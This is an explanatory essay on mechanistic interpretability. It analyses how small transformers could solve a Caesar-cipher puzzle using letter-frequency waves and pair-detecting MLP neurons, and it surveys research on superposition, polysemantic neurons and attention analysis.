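S(ω) = F(ω) · T(ω)*

where the star means the complex conjugate. Each wave in the scores depends only on the same wave in the letter frequencies, so a network can process the waves separately.

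If the ciphertext frequencies exactly match the template for the true shift X, the scores are

s_k = (1/26) · Σ_ω |T(ω)|² · cos(2πω(k − X)/26)

with ω running from 0 to 25. Every cosine equals 1 when k = X, so all the waves add up there. This also proves Pete's lemma, since the formula depends only on the distance between k and X and is largest when that distance is zero.

The wave with zero cycles is constant and doesn't help to distinguish shifts. Each wave with 1 to 12 cycles takes two dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine, and the wave with 13 cycles takes one. A model therefore needs at most 25 dimensions to compute the scores exactly. With fewer dimensions, it would have to discard some waves and would lose least by keeping those with the largest |T(ω)|². The same applies when the residual stream is wide but the heads are narrow, because W_V compresses everything that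 passes through a head.

In Wilhelm's frequency table, the strongest wave has 7 cycles, followed by those with 2, 5, 12 and 8. Together these five account for about 72 percent of the squared variation in letter frequencies and take up only ten dimensions. Adding the waves with 4 and 6 cycles brings the total to about 90 percent in 14 dimensions. The waves with 1, 3, 9, 10 and 11 cycles each contribute about 2 percent or less.

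Even the strongest wave is not enough on its own. With 7 cycles, the cosine is 1 at the right shift and 0.97 at the shifts 11 places away on either side, which is largely why those shifts are the closest rivals. With 2 cycles, the cosine falls to 0.57 at those same shifts. The 7-cycle wave can also distinguish shifts 13 places apart, which the 2-cycle wave can't, so the two together are much more useful than either alone.

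Being narrow hurts a network more on the counting task that Behrens and colleagues study, where the network must recover the count of a particular symbol. With uniform attention, their construction needs at least 29 dimensions for an alphabet of 32 symbols. A cipher solver doesn't have to recover individual counts and needs only approximate values for the 26 scores, as long as the correct shift's score is still the highest.

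A researcher could look for waves in a trained model by taking the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix across the 26 letters and of the unembedding matrix across the 26 shifts. In a narrow model that does frequency analysis, both transforms should be concentrated on the same few values of ω. In a wide model, all the waves may be present, and M can have its shifted rows without any obvious pattern in either matrix. Networks trained on modular addition do show this concentration, although their circuits also involve an MLP.

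The expected values of ω depend on the template and the data. A template of log frequencies emphasises rare letters, so it ranks the waves differently from a template of plain frequencies. The three-letter words in easy and medium modes have their own letter frequencies, so a researcher would have to compute the ranking from those words before comparing it with the weights.

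## What an MLP layer can add to the cipher solver

Averaging letters discards their order, so a solver that only counts letters treats "wkh" and "hwk" as the same text, although at shift 3 they stand for "the" and "eth". In short texts, letter order is strong evidence about the shift. A transformer can use this evidence with attention alone, but it usually needs fewer heads if it has an MLP layer between two attention layers.

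### Counting letter pairs

Suppose a head in the first attention layer copies the previous letter to each position, into dimensions of the residual stream that the current letter doesn't occupy. Each position then holds two one-hot codes. If a second attention layer averages these vectors, the result contains the separate frequencies of the current and previous letters, but not how often each pair occurred together.

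For example, take one text in which a follows x and b follows y, and another in which a follows y and b follows x. Averaged over the positions of a and b, the two texts are identical. Now add an MLP between the attention layers, with the neuron

ReLU(a + x − 1)

where a is 1 if the current letter is a, and x is 1 if the previous letter is x. The neuron outputs 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise.

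| | a after x, b after y | a after y, b after x |
|---|---|---|
| Average of current letters | a: 1/2, b: 1/2 | a: 1/2, b: 1/2 |
| Average of previous letters | x: 1/2, y: 1/2 | x: 1/2, y: 1/2 |
| Average of the neuron | 1/2 | 0 |

The neuron has to act before the averaging, because an MLP placed after the averaging would receive the same input for both texts and therefore give the same output.

Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove the general rule in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that if m entries are each 0 or 1, ReLU(their sum − (m − 1)) is 1 exactly when all of them are 1. They use such neurons to turn several separately copied letters into a single code for the whole sequence.

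Once the neurons have marked the pairs, the rest of the solver can work as before. Let g(i, j) be the fraction of positions at which letter j follows letter i, and P(j | i) the probability that it does so in English. Apart from the first letter, the log-likelihood per letter of shift k is

Σ_ij g(i, j) · log P(j − k | i − k)

This is linear in the pair frequencies, so the second attention layer can average the neurons and the unembedding can hold the logarithms.

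The ciphertext "wk", which decrypts to "th" at shift 3 and "es" at shift 18, shows how letter pairs help. Multiplying the single-letter frequencies in Wilhelm's table gives 0.55 percent for "th" and 0.80 percent for "es", so a solver that scores each letter independently ranks shift 18 first. But the textbook *Cryptography* gives the actual pair frequencies as 3.15 percent for "th" and 1.45 percent for "es", so a solver that uses them ranks shift 3 first.

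Some pairs help much less. "An", "er" and "re" are all shifts of one another, and the same textbook lists their frequencies as 1.72, 1.54 and 1.48 percent. A ciphertext pair that could be any of the three therefore does little to distinguish the corresponding shifts.

In easy and medium modes, an MLP could also recognise whole words. The first layer McDougall describes has two heads, which is enough to copy the previous letter and the one before it. The neuron ReLU(w + k + h − 2) would then detect "wkh", where w, k and h are each 1 if that letter is in the right position and 0 otherwise. Spaces separate the three-letter words, so any three consecutive letters form a complete word. Word detectors should be most useful in medium mode, where letter frequencies are probably less informative.

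### How many neurons the pairs need

With one neuron per pair, an alphabet of 26 letters needs 26² = 676 neurons. Because the shift is unknown, the model can't keep only the neurons for common English pairs. To use "th", it needs a neuron for each of the 26 pairs that "th" can become. The same 26 neurons also cover "es", and another 26 cover "an", "er" and "re". Adding 26 for "he" brings the total to 78 neurons, which cover six pairs that make up about 12 percent of letter pairs in English.

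A single neuron can also help detect many pairs of inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a design in which each neuron detects whether at least two inputs from a random subset are active. A later layer then tests whether a particular pair is active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs. For m inputs, the number of neurons grows roughly as m^(2/3), while the number of pairs grows as m².

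These savings apply to very large m and may not help with an alphabet. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists a bound proportional to log⁸ m for inputs that each have their own dimension. The cipher has 52 inputs (26 current letters and 26 previous ones), so log⁸ m is about 59,000 before the constant factor, far more than the number of neurons needed to give each pair its own.

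Experiments are more informative at this scale. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with one layer of ReLU neurons to detect every pair among 100 inputs, with three active at a time in most runs. There are 4,950 pairs, and the standard network had 1,000 neurons. Each neuron learned roughly two weights, one positive and one negative, and assigned one or the other to each input with no visible pattern. For any given pair, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of their two weights. With typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.05, the average outputs of the groups are:

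| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These values ignore interference from other active inputs. Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Every neuron contributes to every pair this way, and averaging over many neurons reduces the interference. Newgas found that networks used this shared method even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron.

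The method should suit the cipher, where only two of the 52 inputs are active at each position. The model reads out a pair with a weighted sum of neurons, so it can do this before or after the second attention layer averages them and get the same result. The solver also needs only 26 scores, not all 676 pair frequencies, so it may need even fewer neurons. However, with 100 inputs and ten or more active at once, Newgas's networks began to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

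### An MLP after the last attention layer

An MLP at the end of the network can add much less. If letters are independent, the log-likelihood of each shift is a weighted sum of the letter counts. The unembedding can compute this sum exactly, so no nonlinear function of the same counts can give better probabilities.

An averaging model lacks one thing, the number of letters, and here a final MLP can help. Under a causal mask, the position vector can include an entry, late, that is 0 near the beginning of the text and 1 further on. Suppose that each score s_k lies between 0 and C. The neuron

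ReLU(s_k + C · late − C)

then outputs 0 at early positions and s_k at late ones. If W_out adds this output to the logit for shift k, the logit doubles at late positions. This squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two shifts, just as twice as many letters in the same proportions should. One such step takes 26 neurons, and further steps would follow the growing evidence more closely. The top-ranked shift stays the same, but the loss falls. Attention can achieve something similar with a special token at the beginning of the text.

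An MLP can also widen the gap between nearly equal scores, as some neurons do in McDougall's November model, which classifies running totals. In the cipher, though, nearly equal scores usually mean that the evidence is weak. If two shifts are equally likely, assigning each a probability of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69, while assigning 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other gives 1.20. Widening the gap would help only where the scores differ by less than the evidence justifies, for example because a narrow head has discarded some of the waves that make up the letter frequencies.

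Letters in real text are not independent, which leaves some room for improvement. In easy mode, "the" is so common that t, h and e tend to be frequent together, and a neuron could respond to a high total for their enciphered forms. But it would respond the same way if the three letters came from different words. Neurons that act before the averaging don't have this problem.

### Conjunctions without an MLP

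The softmax in an attention head is also nonlinear, and it can detect pairs of letters. Suppose the first layer has again copied the previous letter to each position. A head in the second layer gives a position a score of ln 100 if its letter is a, plus ln 100 if the previous letter is x. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, the two contributions multiply. Compared with a position that has neither letter, a position with one gets 100 times the weight, and a position with both gets 10,000 times the weight.

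In the text where a follows x and b follows y, this head puts 99.99 percent of its attention on the a. In the text where a follows y and b follows x, each position matches once, so the a gets 50 percent. If the head copies only the letter a, its output is about 1 for the first text and 0.5 for the second. Two attention layers can therefore distinguish the texts without an MLP.

However, the head does not measure well how often a pair occurs. In a longer text, a single "xa" already takes nearly all of its attention, so a second one changes little, whereas it would double an MLP neuron's average activation. The head also detects only one pair, while an MLP can have hundreds of neurons to detect different pairs.

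Tom Pollak's worklog *Interpreting a Trigram Model* reports measurements on a task of this kind. The puzzle model has one attention head before its 20-neuron MLP. Its training sequences are mostly random tokens from a vocabulary of 75, with a few fixed triples X, Y, Z mixed in. After Y, the model should predict Z only if the token before Y was X. Pollak trained another model without the MLP and compared the two.

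| | With MLP | Without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Triples predicted correctly | 267 (96.4%) | 251 (90.6%) |
| Average probability of the correct token | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Training loss | 4.157 | 4.176 |

Pollak saw no meaningful difference and concluded that the task doesn't require an MLP. The percentages imply 277 triples, so the model without the MLP missed 26 and the original missed 10. Attention alone can evidently solve most triples, but adding the MLP may prevent more than half of the errors that remain. With only one model of each kind, some of the gap could be due to chance in training.

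Pollak's worklog also shows where the original model probably detects the triples. The positions that gave the previous token more than 20 percent of their attention were exactly those where the model gave the correct third token a probability above 20 percent. The QK circuit can produce this pattern because it can give each pair of tokens its own score. The match is a correlation, since Pollak did not change the attention weights to test whether the predictions would change too.

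The worklog ends before Pollak works out how the QK circuit combines the tokens' identities with their positions, or what the MLP does. He guesses that the MLP separates overlapping outputs of the head, which would let the head store more triples. This is plausible because the head has only 16 dimensions, but he did not test it.

Removing the MLP from a trained model shows whether that model relies on it, but not whether a model trained without one could learn the task. The tutorial *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* trains a one-layer model to reverse a list of numbers from 0 to 3 and add 1 to each, mod 4. Setting the MLP's output weights to zero reduces accuracy from 100 to 17.67 percent, and doing the same to the attention layer reduces it to 29.19 percent. The tutorial concludes that the task needs both layers, but a different model might manage without the MLP. Adding 1 mod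 4 only swaps each one-hot code for another, which a matrix can do, so with enough dimensions the head's OV circuit could add the 1 while copying the number.

### What it costs to replace an MLP with attention

Sometimes an MLP removes the need for one attention head. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) considers models that predict the next symbol by finding earlier places where the last k symbols occurred. The second attention layer must compare a summary of the latest k symbols with a summary of the k symbols before each earlier position. Two heads in the first layer can produce one summary each.

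With only one head, the model gets one summary from attention, and the MLP can construct the other from it. The head weights the k preceding symbols in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9 and so on, with the largest weight on the oldest. The oldest symbol always gets more than two thirds of the total weight, so neurons with a threshold of one half can pick it out. The MLP then removes that symbol from the summary and adds the current one, which moves the summary forward by one place. The paper proves that suitable weights exist for any k, but its analysis of training covers only k = 1 and assumes that the MLP already works.

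Svete and Cotterell find similar trade-offs. To use the previous n − 1 symbols, a transformer can have n − 1 heads in one layer or one head in each of n − 1 layers. A single head in a single layer is also enough if a deeper MLP decodes its output. They conclude that looking at individual components can't reliably show whether a model uses sequences of n symbols. So a cipher model with no pair-detecting neurons might still use pairs.

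An MLP can even be turned into attention heads one neuron at a time. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that an MLP layer with ℓ neurons equals a sum of ℓ heads, each with an internal dimension of 1. Their theorem applies to activation functions such as SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

Let z be the weighted sum that a neuron computes at some position. The corresponding head attends only to that position and an added bias token. Their attention scores are z and 0, so the softmax puts a weight of 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) on the neuron's position. Their values are also z and 0, so the weighted average is z / (1 + exp(−z)), which is SiLU(z). W_O then adds this to the residual stream just as W_out would.

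Multiplying the score by a large number brings the result close to ReLU. For the pair neuron, z = a + x − 1 is 1, 0 or −1. With scores of 10z, the head outputs 0.99995, 0 and −0.00005, while the neuron would output 1, 0 and 0.

The conversion requires the extra token, an unusual attention mask and a very large number of heads. Each MLP layer in GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons, so the conversion would add 49,152 heads to each layer's existing 96. In a small model with a 32-dimensional residual stream, a neuron has 64 weights plus a bias, and the head that replaces it has 128 weights.

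Other theorems use far fewer layers and heads but have other requirements. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that two attention layers with linear maps can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, over a bounded range of inputs. The basic step imitates a ReLU with upper and lower limits by laying out p evenly spaced output values and having a head attend to the one nearest the correct answer. For outputs between 0 and 1, a hundred values keep the spacing error to 0.01, but there is further error because softmax attention is never perfectly concentrated. Also, p must exceed the length of the text, and a linear map has to expand the sequence to p positions before the head reads it. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) needs only one layer with one head, again with linear maps.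 These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

If McDougall's cipher model has no MLP, its four heads are far too few to give each letter pair its own head. But one head could cover a whole family of pairs. "Th" and "es" both move 14 places forward in the alphabet, wrapping around after z, and so do all their enciphered forms. A first-layer head could attend to the previous letter and copy it whenever the current letter is 14 places further on. In English text, the copied letter would most often stand for t, so it would be good evidence about the shift. The second layer could average these copies, and the unembedding could compare the average with a template that peaks at t. In such a first-layer head, the QK score for two neighbouring letters should depend on how far apart they are in the alphabet and hardly at all on which letters they are.

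## Why MLP layers make a model harder to read

In an attention-only model, a researcher can multiply the weight matrices together to get tables that link each input character to each possible answer. An MLP layer prevents this, and its neurons often lack a clear meaning that the researcher could use instead. Attention-only models can be hard to read too, though, and some recent evidence suggests that neurons are more useful units of analysis than researchers had thought.

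### Nine paths from the text to the answer

Elhage and colleagues write the logits of a one-layer attention-only model as a sum over paths. If t_j is the one-hot code of the character at position j, the logits at position i are

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

leaving out constants and layer normalisation. The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, and each head h adds a term of its own. With the attention weights A held fixed, only multiplication and addition remain. Each product of matrices is a table with a row for every shift and a column for every character.

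McDougall describes the cipher model as having two layers with two attention heads each. At each layer, information can bypass the heads or pass through either one, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 paths through the model: one direct path, four through a single head, and four through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call two heads in series a virtual attention head, because together they act like one head with its own attention pattern. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous character form a virtual head that attends two characters back.

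In easy mode, each path has a table of 26 × 27 = 702 entries. Nine tables, with 6,318 entries in total, describe everything the model does with the characters it attends to, except for the effect of any position vectors, which need their own tables. Some of the nine may hardly matter. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, removing the virtual heads had little effect on the loss.

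The attention scores need tables as well. A first-layer head scores pairs of characters, so its table has 27 × 27 entries. In the second layer, the query and the key each have three parts, one from the embedding and one from each first-layer head, so each head's score is a sum of nine terms. This takes more work, but every term is still a product of known matrices.

Researchers can even use such tables to predict a model's mistakes. A head's QK table links the current token to an earlier one, and its OV table links the earlier token to the prediction, but no table covers all three tokens. So, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

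### What a ReLU breaks

If we put an MLP layer between the two attention layers, the nine paths remain, because information can still pass around the MLP through the residual stream. Three more paths lead from the MLP's output to the logits, one directly and two through the second-layer heads, and these have tables too. We can also expand each neuron's input into paths from the text. But we can't join those paths to the three that lead to the logits, because the ReLU lies between them.

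Suppose the direct path adds 1 to a neuron's input and an attention head adds −1. The neuron outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. If each contribution passed through the ReLU separately, the total would be ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. The neuron's output is therefore not a sum of separate contributions from the two paths.

Ignoring the ReLU doesn't work either. For example, if two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each with an output weight of 1, the layer outputs the absolute value of x. But multiplying the input weights by the output weights gives 1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 0, as though the layer did nothing.

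The layer does behave linearly for as long as the same neurons stay active. In the example, it outputs x when x is positive and −x when x is negative. In general, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The layer then computes

W_out D (W_in x + b)

and all the inputs that share the same D form a linear region. Inside a region, we can multiply the matrices through the MLP again, but each region has its own set of tables. With 20 neurons, there are up to 2^20 sets of active neurons, or about a million, although a model may use only a small share of them.

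Crossing from one of these regions to the next usually switches a single neuron on or off, which adds or removes that neuron's contribution and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. Black and colleagues have proposed that the regions themselves are the right units to interpret, a view they call the "polytope lens". *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) summarises it as the view that a region can have one consistent meaning even where a direction has several.

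For a cipher solver, the difficulty depends on what reaches the MLP. If the first attention layer only copies the previous character, the MLP has at most 27 × 27 = 729 possible inputs in easy mode, and a researcher could list every region the model uses. If the first layer averages the whole text, there are far too many possible inputs to list.

### Two models without an MLP

McDougall's October 2023 sorting model shows how short an explanation can be when a model has no MLP. At each step, the model copies the smallest number larger than the current one. Given the list 7, 5, 12, 3 and a separator, it first attends from the separator to the smallest number and outputs 3, then 5, 7 and 12. There are 52 possible tokens, so each of the two heads has a QK table and an OV table of 52 × 52 entries, and the rule is visible in them as a pattern near the diagonal.

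According to McDougall's solution, one head handles numbers from about 28 to 37 and the other handles most of the rest. McDougall also says the model can make errors on lists with large jumps because they were rare in training.

However, the same task and architecture can produce different circuits. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* reports that both heads at first copied overlapping ranges of numbers and later divided the range between them, even without weight decay. But when the training lists had smaller gaps between numbers, averaging about 2.2 instead of 4.7, one head gradually stopped copying and began to lower the logits of the numbers it attended to. This suppression made the model more confident, although the head would appear to work against sorting if examined alone.

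The 9,600-parameter symbol counter from Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) is much more complicated. Its symbols are the letters a to j. In *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, Eric Enouen found that the model uses four methods, each with its own second-layer head, whereas the obvious method would treat all ten letters alike.

| Symbols | Second-layer head | What the head does |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | Attends to b if it is present, otherwise to the beginning token |
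| f | 1 | Attends to f if it is present, otherwise to g, d or h |
| a, d, g, h | 2 | Reads marks that the first layer has left at later positions |
| c, e, i, j | 3 | Attends less to the beginning token the more of these symbols occur |

The first two methods are simple. In the first layer, b attends only to itself or to the beginning token, and no other symbol attends to b, so its vector stays distinctive. Head 0 can then detect b directly. What head 0 copies from b differs from what it copies from the beginning token by just enough to raise the count by one. Head 1 does the same for f.

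Each first-layer head detects one of the symbols a, d, g and h. Once that symbol has occurred, every later symbol except b and f attends to it and receives a mark. Late positions therefore hold a record of which of the four have occurred, which head 2 reads. Enouen tested this by forcing head 2 to attend to a fixed position. Accuracy was 100 percent when head 2 attended to the last position that wasn't b or f, and 0.2 percent when it attended to the first.

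The method for c, e, i and j works through the attention scores. Each first-layer head copies one of these symbols to the answer token, the final token, where the model produces the count. Each copied symbol partly cancels the query that head 3 uses there to attend to the beginning token. The score falls from 19.2 with none of the four symbols to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 as more of them occur. Attention to the beginning token favours low counts, so the predicted count rises as it weakens. The first symbol lowers the score by 7.6 and each of the others by about 2.6, so the score alone can't explain why the count rises in equal steps. The steps must also depend on the softmax and on what the head copies from other tokens.

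Enouen also replaced the output of each second-layer head with its average. Accuracy fell to 0 percent on inputs containing symbols from that head's group and stayed at 100 percent on other inputs. The prediction dropped by roughly the number of distinct symbols in the group. These results are strong evidence for the four-way split. They also show that a small attention-only model can have a solution nobody would guess from the task, even though every step is readable.

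### Neurons with more than one meaning

If each neuron had one clear meaning, the ReLU would matter less. A researcher could use the tables to find out what activates each neuron and what it does to the logits, then name it and treat it as a step in the algorithm. Elhage and colleagues saw several reasons to expect neurons to have clear meanings. One is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to line up features with neurons. The residual stream has no such constraint. It can be rotated, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, so its individual entries needn't mean anything.

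In practice, they found it hard to form hypotheses about neurons in language models, except for those about 5 percent of the way through, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. This left a large gap in their account, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of n dimensions linearly representing many more than n features. For example, a model can store three features in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product with an arrow gives the reading for its feature. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two negative ones. If the first and second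 are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the active features appear at half strength. The arrangement therefore works well as long as features are rarely active together, but the horizontal axis alone responds to all three features.

Superposition occurs in toy models, but in large language models it is still a hypothesis, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses. Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron that responded to three kinds of text, including phrases like "many of". No other neuron in the layer distinguished the three cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because it combined the neuron's output with the residual stream, which also carried the current token.

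Forcing the model to rely on the MLP's output alone did not solve the problem. In a model trained that way, one neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns, after which the model predicted words such as "was", and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", after which it predicted "acy". Anthropic gives a formula for how this can work. If a neuron outputs x, three possible answers can have the logits x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8, so the most likely answer changes as x increases.

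| Neuron's output | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | **7** |

In a cipher solver, one neuron could favour three different shifts, depending on how strongly it activates. Someone who looked only at its output weights of 1, 3 and 5 would think it always favours the third.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that even interpretable features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that includes them all can become too large to study. Newgas's pair-detecting networks are a small example, since every neuron contributes to every pair. If the 1,000 neurons divide evenly into the four groups described earlier, removing one changes the estimate for any pair by at most about 0.004. The correct value is 0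 or 1, so a researcher who removed neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides experimental support for the idea that a narrow layer can closely imitate a wide one. It trains an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate an MLP layer with 8,192 neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. The smaller layer succeeded with a normalised squared error of 0.078. This shows that such compression is possible for features learned from real text, but not that the MLP layers of ordinary language models are compressed versions of something wider.

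### Anthropic's attempt on handwritten digits

In January 2024, the month of the cipher puzzle, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that it had failed to understand some very small networks that classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers had thought this would be easier than working on language models, but they found it harder than expected and moved on.

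The team could interpret a digit classifier without a hidden layer, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. With even one hidden layer, the neurons became "inscrutable", and the team knew of no mechanistic account of how such a network classifies digits. It thought researchers had made little progress more generally with MLP layers in small but real networks, despite successes with parts of more sophisticated ones.

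Anthropic then trained a second kind of network to rewrite the activations of models with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons as combinations of a few features. Many of the features looked like templates, each for one way of drawing one digit, and they raised the logit of the right digit. None looked like the edges, lines or loops a person might use to build up a digit.

The team doubted that these were the network's real features and not just clusters of similar images. If the network had a true number of features, adding more should have stopped helping at some point, but they found no such point. To reproduce the activations accurately, they needed either about as many features as there were images or many active features per image.

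They suggested that superposition might be hiding the features, or that small networks might be unusual and have no crisp features to find. They asked readers to treat the report like preliminary results at a lab meeting, so it is better evidence of how the problem looked in early 2024 than of what is possible. A cipher solver should be easier to interpret in one respect, because we can calculate the frequency templates and letter pairs for each shift before examining the model, whereas nobody knows in advance what features a digit classifier ought to use.

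### Attention heads have similar problems

The path expansion is simple because it holds the attention weights fixed, but those weights change with every input. Fixing them is much like fixing the set of active neurons, because both make the rest of the computation linear for one text. This is easier with an attention head, which uses a single weight for everything it copies from a given position, while each neuron in an MLP layer switches on or off separately. But a table of what a head copies doesn't show why it attended to a particular position.

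Sometimes the main thing to explain is why a head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku completing a text about "Aunt Sally" with "Sally" the second time "Aunt" appears. With attention fixed, the explanation is only that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Splitting the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features showed that the heads were responding partly to names in general and partly to the names of aunts and uncles. When the feature for aunt and uncle names was removed from the relevant heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

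The method explains the attention scores but not how they jointly determine the attention weights, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every other position. The symbol counter's method for c, e, i and j is a small example of this difficulty, since it relies on how strongly the model attends to the beginning token.

Attention heads can also perform several functions, as polysemantic neurons do. In the symbol counter, one first-layer head marks positions after an a and also copies i to the answer token. Several heads may also share one function. In a toy experiment, Anthropic's team trained a model to compress five simple attention features into two heads, and the features overlapped in an arrangement like that of ordinary features in superposition. This overlap tended not to occur when each feature's OV circuit was dense.

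Larger models show signs of the same thing. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a layer with thousands of simple heads to imitate each original attention layer. About a quarter of the simple heads corresponded to work that several original heads shared. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found three such heads that together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

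In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey, McDougall and colleagues trained two substitutes for an attention layer, one in which each feature could combine several heads and one in which each feature had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features were harder to interpret. They treat this as moderate evidence for superposition in attention, and say the main unsolved problem is explaining why models attend where they do. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also starts from a lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token.

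Even an analysis of a small attention-only model can contain mistakes. After publishing their analysis, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the software behind one diagram. The corrected version showed more interaction between heads than they had described, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Are neurons better units than researchers thought?

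Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute the assumption in much recent work that individual neurons are the wrong units of analysis and should be replaced with learned features. They looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". When they left only about 200 neurons unchanged and set the rest to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb.

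Neurons looked worse than learned features in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers measured the MLP's output after W_out had mixed all the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence then removed the remaining gap.

They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 of them into six groups with recognisable roles, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. A single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

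These results show that a few neurons can be enough to control a behaviour, but not that each neuron has only one meaning, since a polysemantic neuron can be useful in a circuit through just one of its meanings. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested more directly how consistent the meanings of neurons are. Judged only by the texts that activated them most strongly, neurons were about as consistent as the features of transcoders, which are wider substitutes trained to imitate MLP layers. Across the full range of activations, neurons were clearly less consistent. Many transcoder features were also copies of single neurons. These copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations in late layers but almost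 none in early layers.

Neurons did worst on specific pairs of words. For each of 1,500 pairs, the researchers chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder feature was responding to the right pair in 75.6 percent of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Yet the chosen neurons' activations distinguished texts with the pair from texts without it very accurately, so a neuron can carry reliable information about a pair even when other text activates it most strongly.

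In a cipher solver, neurons that detect letter pairs would be in an early layer, and even their weak activations would matter because the second attention layer averages them. The evidence in favour of neurons is therefore weakest for the kind of MLP that would help most with the cipher. However, there are few enough letter pairs for each to have its own neuron.

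## How to separate the work of attention from that of the MLP

An investigator can measure what a whole MLP layer contributes even when its single neurons are hard to interpret. But "how much does the MLP do?" can mean what the trained model uses, what that model could work without, or what the architecture needs to learn the task. These can differ, because a model may use its MLP and still work without it if another component compensates. A model may also fail when its MLP is removed, although the same network trained with no MLP would have learned another method that works just as well. Direct attribution and patching mostly show what a model uses, ablation shows what it could work without, and only retraining shows what the architecture needs.

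As a test case, suppose someone has trained a two-layer cipher solver with the standard order of parts: attention, MLP, attention, MLP. (This model is invented, since McDougall's may have no MLP.) The early MLP detects letter pairs, the second attention layer averages the results, and the late MLP adjusts the scores. Each text ends in a space, where we read the answer, so the final character gives no evidence about the shift.

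### Adding up direct contributions

Direct logit attribution is the cheapest method, because it takes one run and changes nothing in the model. It splits each logit into the amounts that the components add to it. Let w_k be the unembedding's vector for shift k, and σ the number by which the last layer normalisation divides. A component with output c then contributes

w_k · c / σ

to the logit for shift k, once the other parts of the normalisation are folded into the matrices. Subtracting the average over all 26 shifts removes any amount that c adds equally to every logit.

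Direct attribution measures only what a component writes straight to the answer. Suppose the second attention layer gives the right shift a lead of 2 over its closest rival, and the late MLP doubles that lead by adding another 2. Direct attribution assigns 2 to attention and 2 to the MLP. But without attention, the MLP would have no lead to double, and the whole 4 would disappear. Whenever an MLP uses attention's output, direct attribution credits the MLP with part of attention's work.

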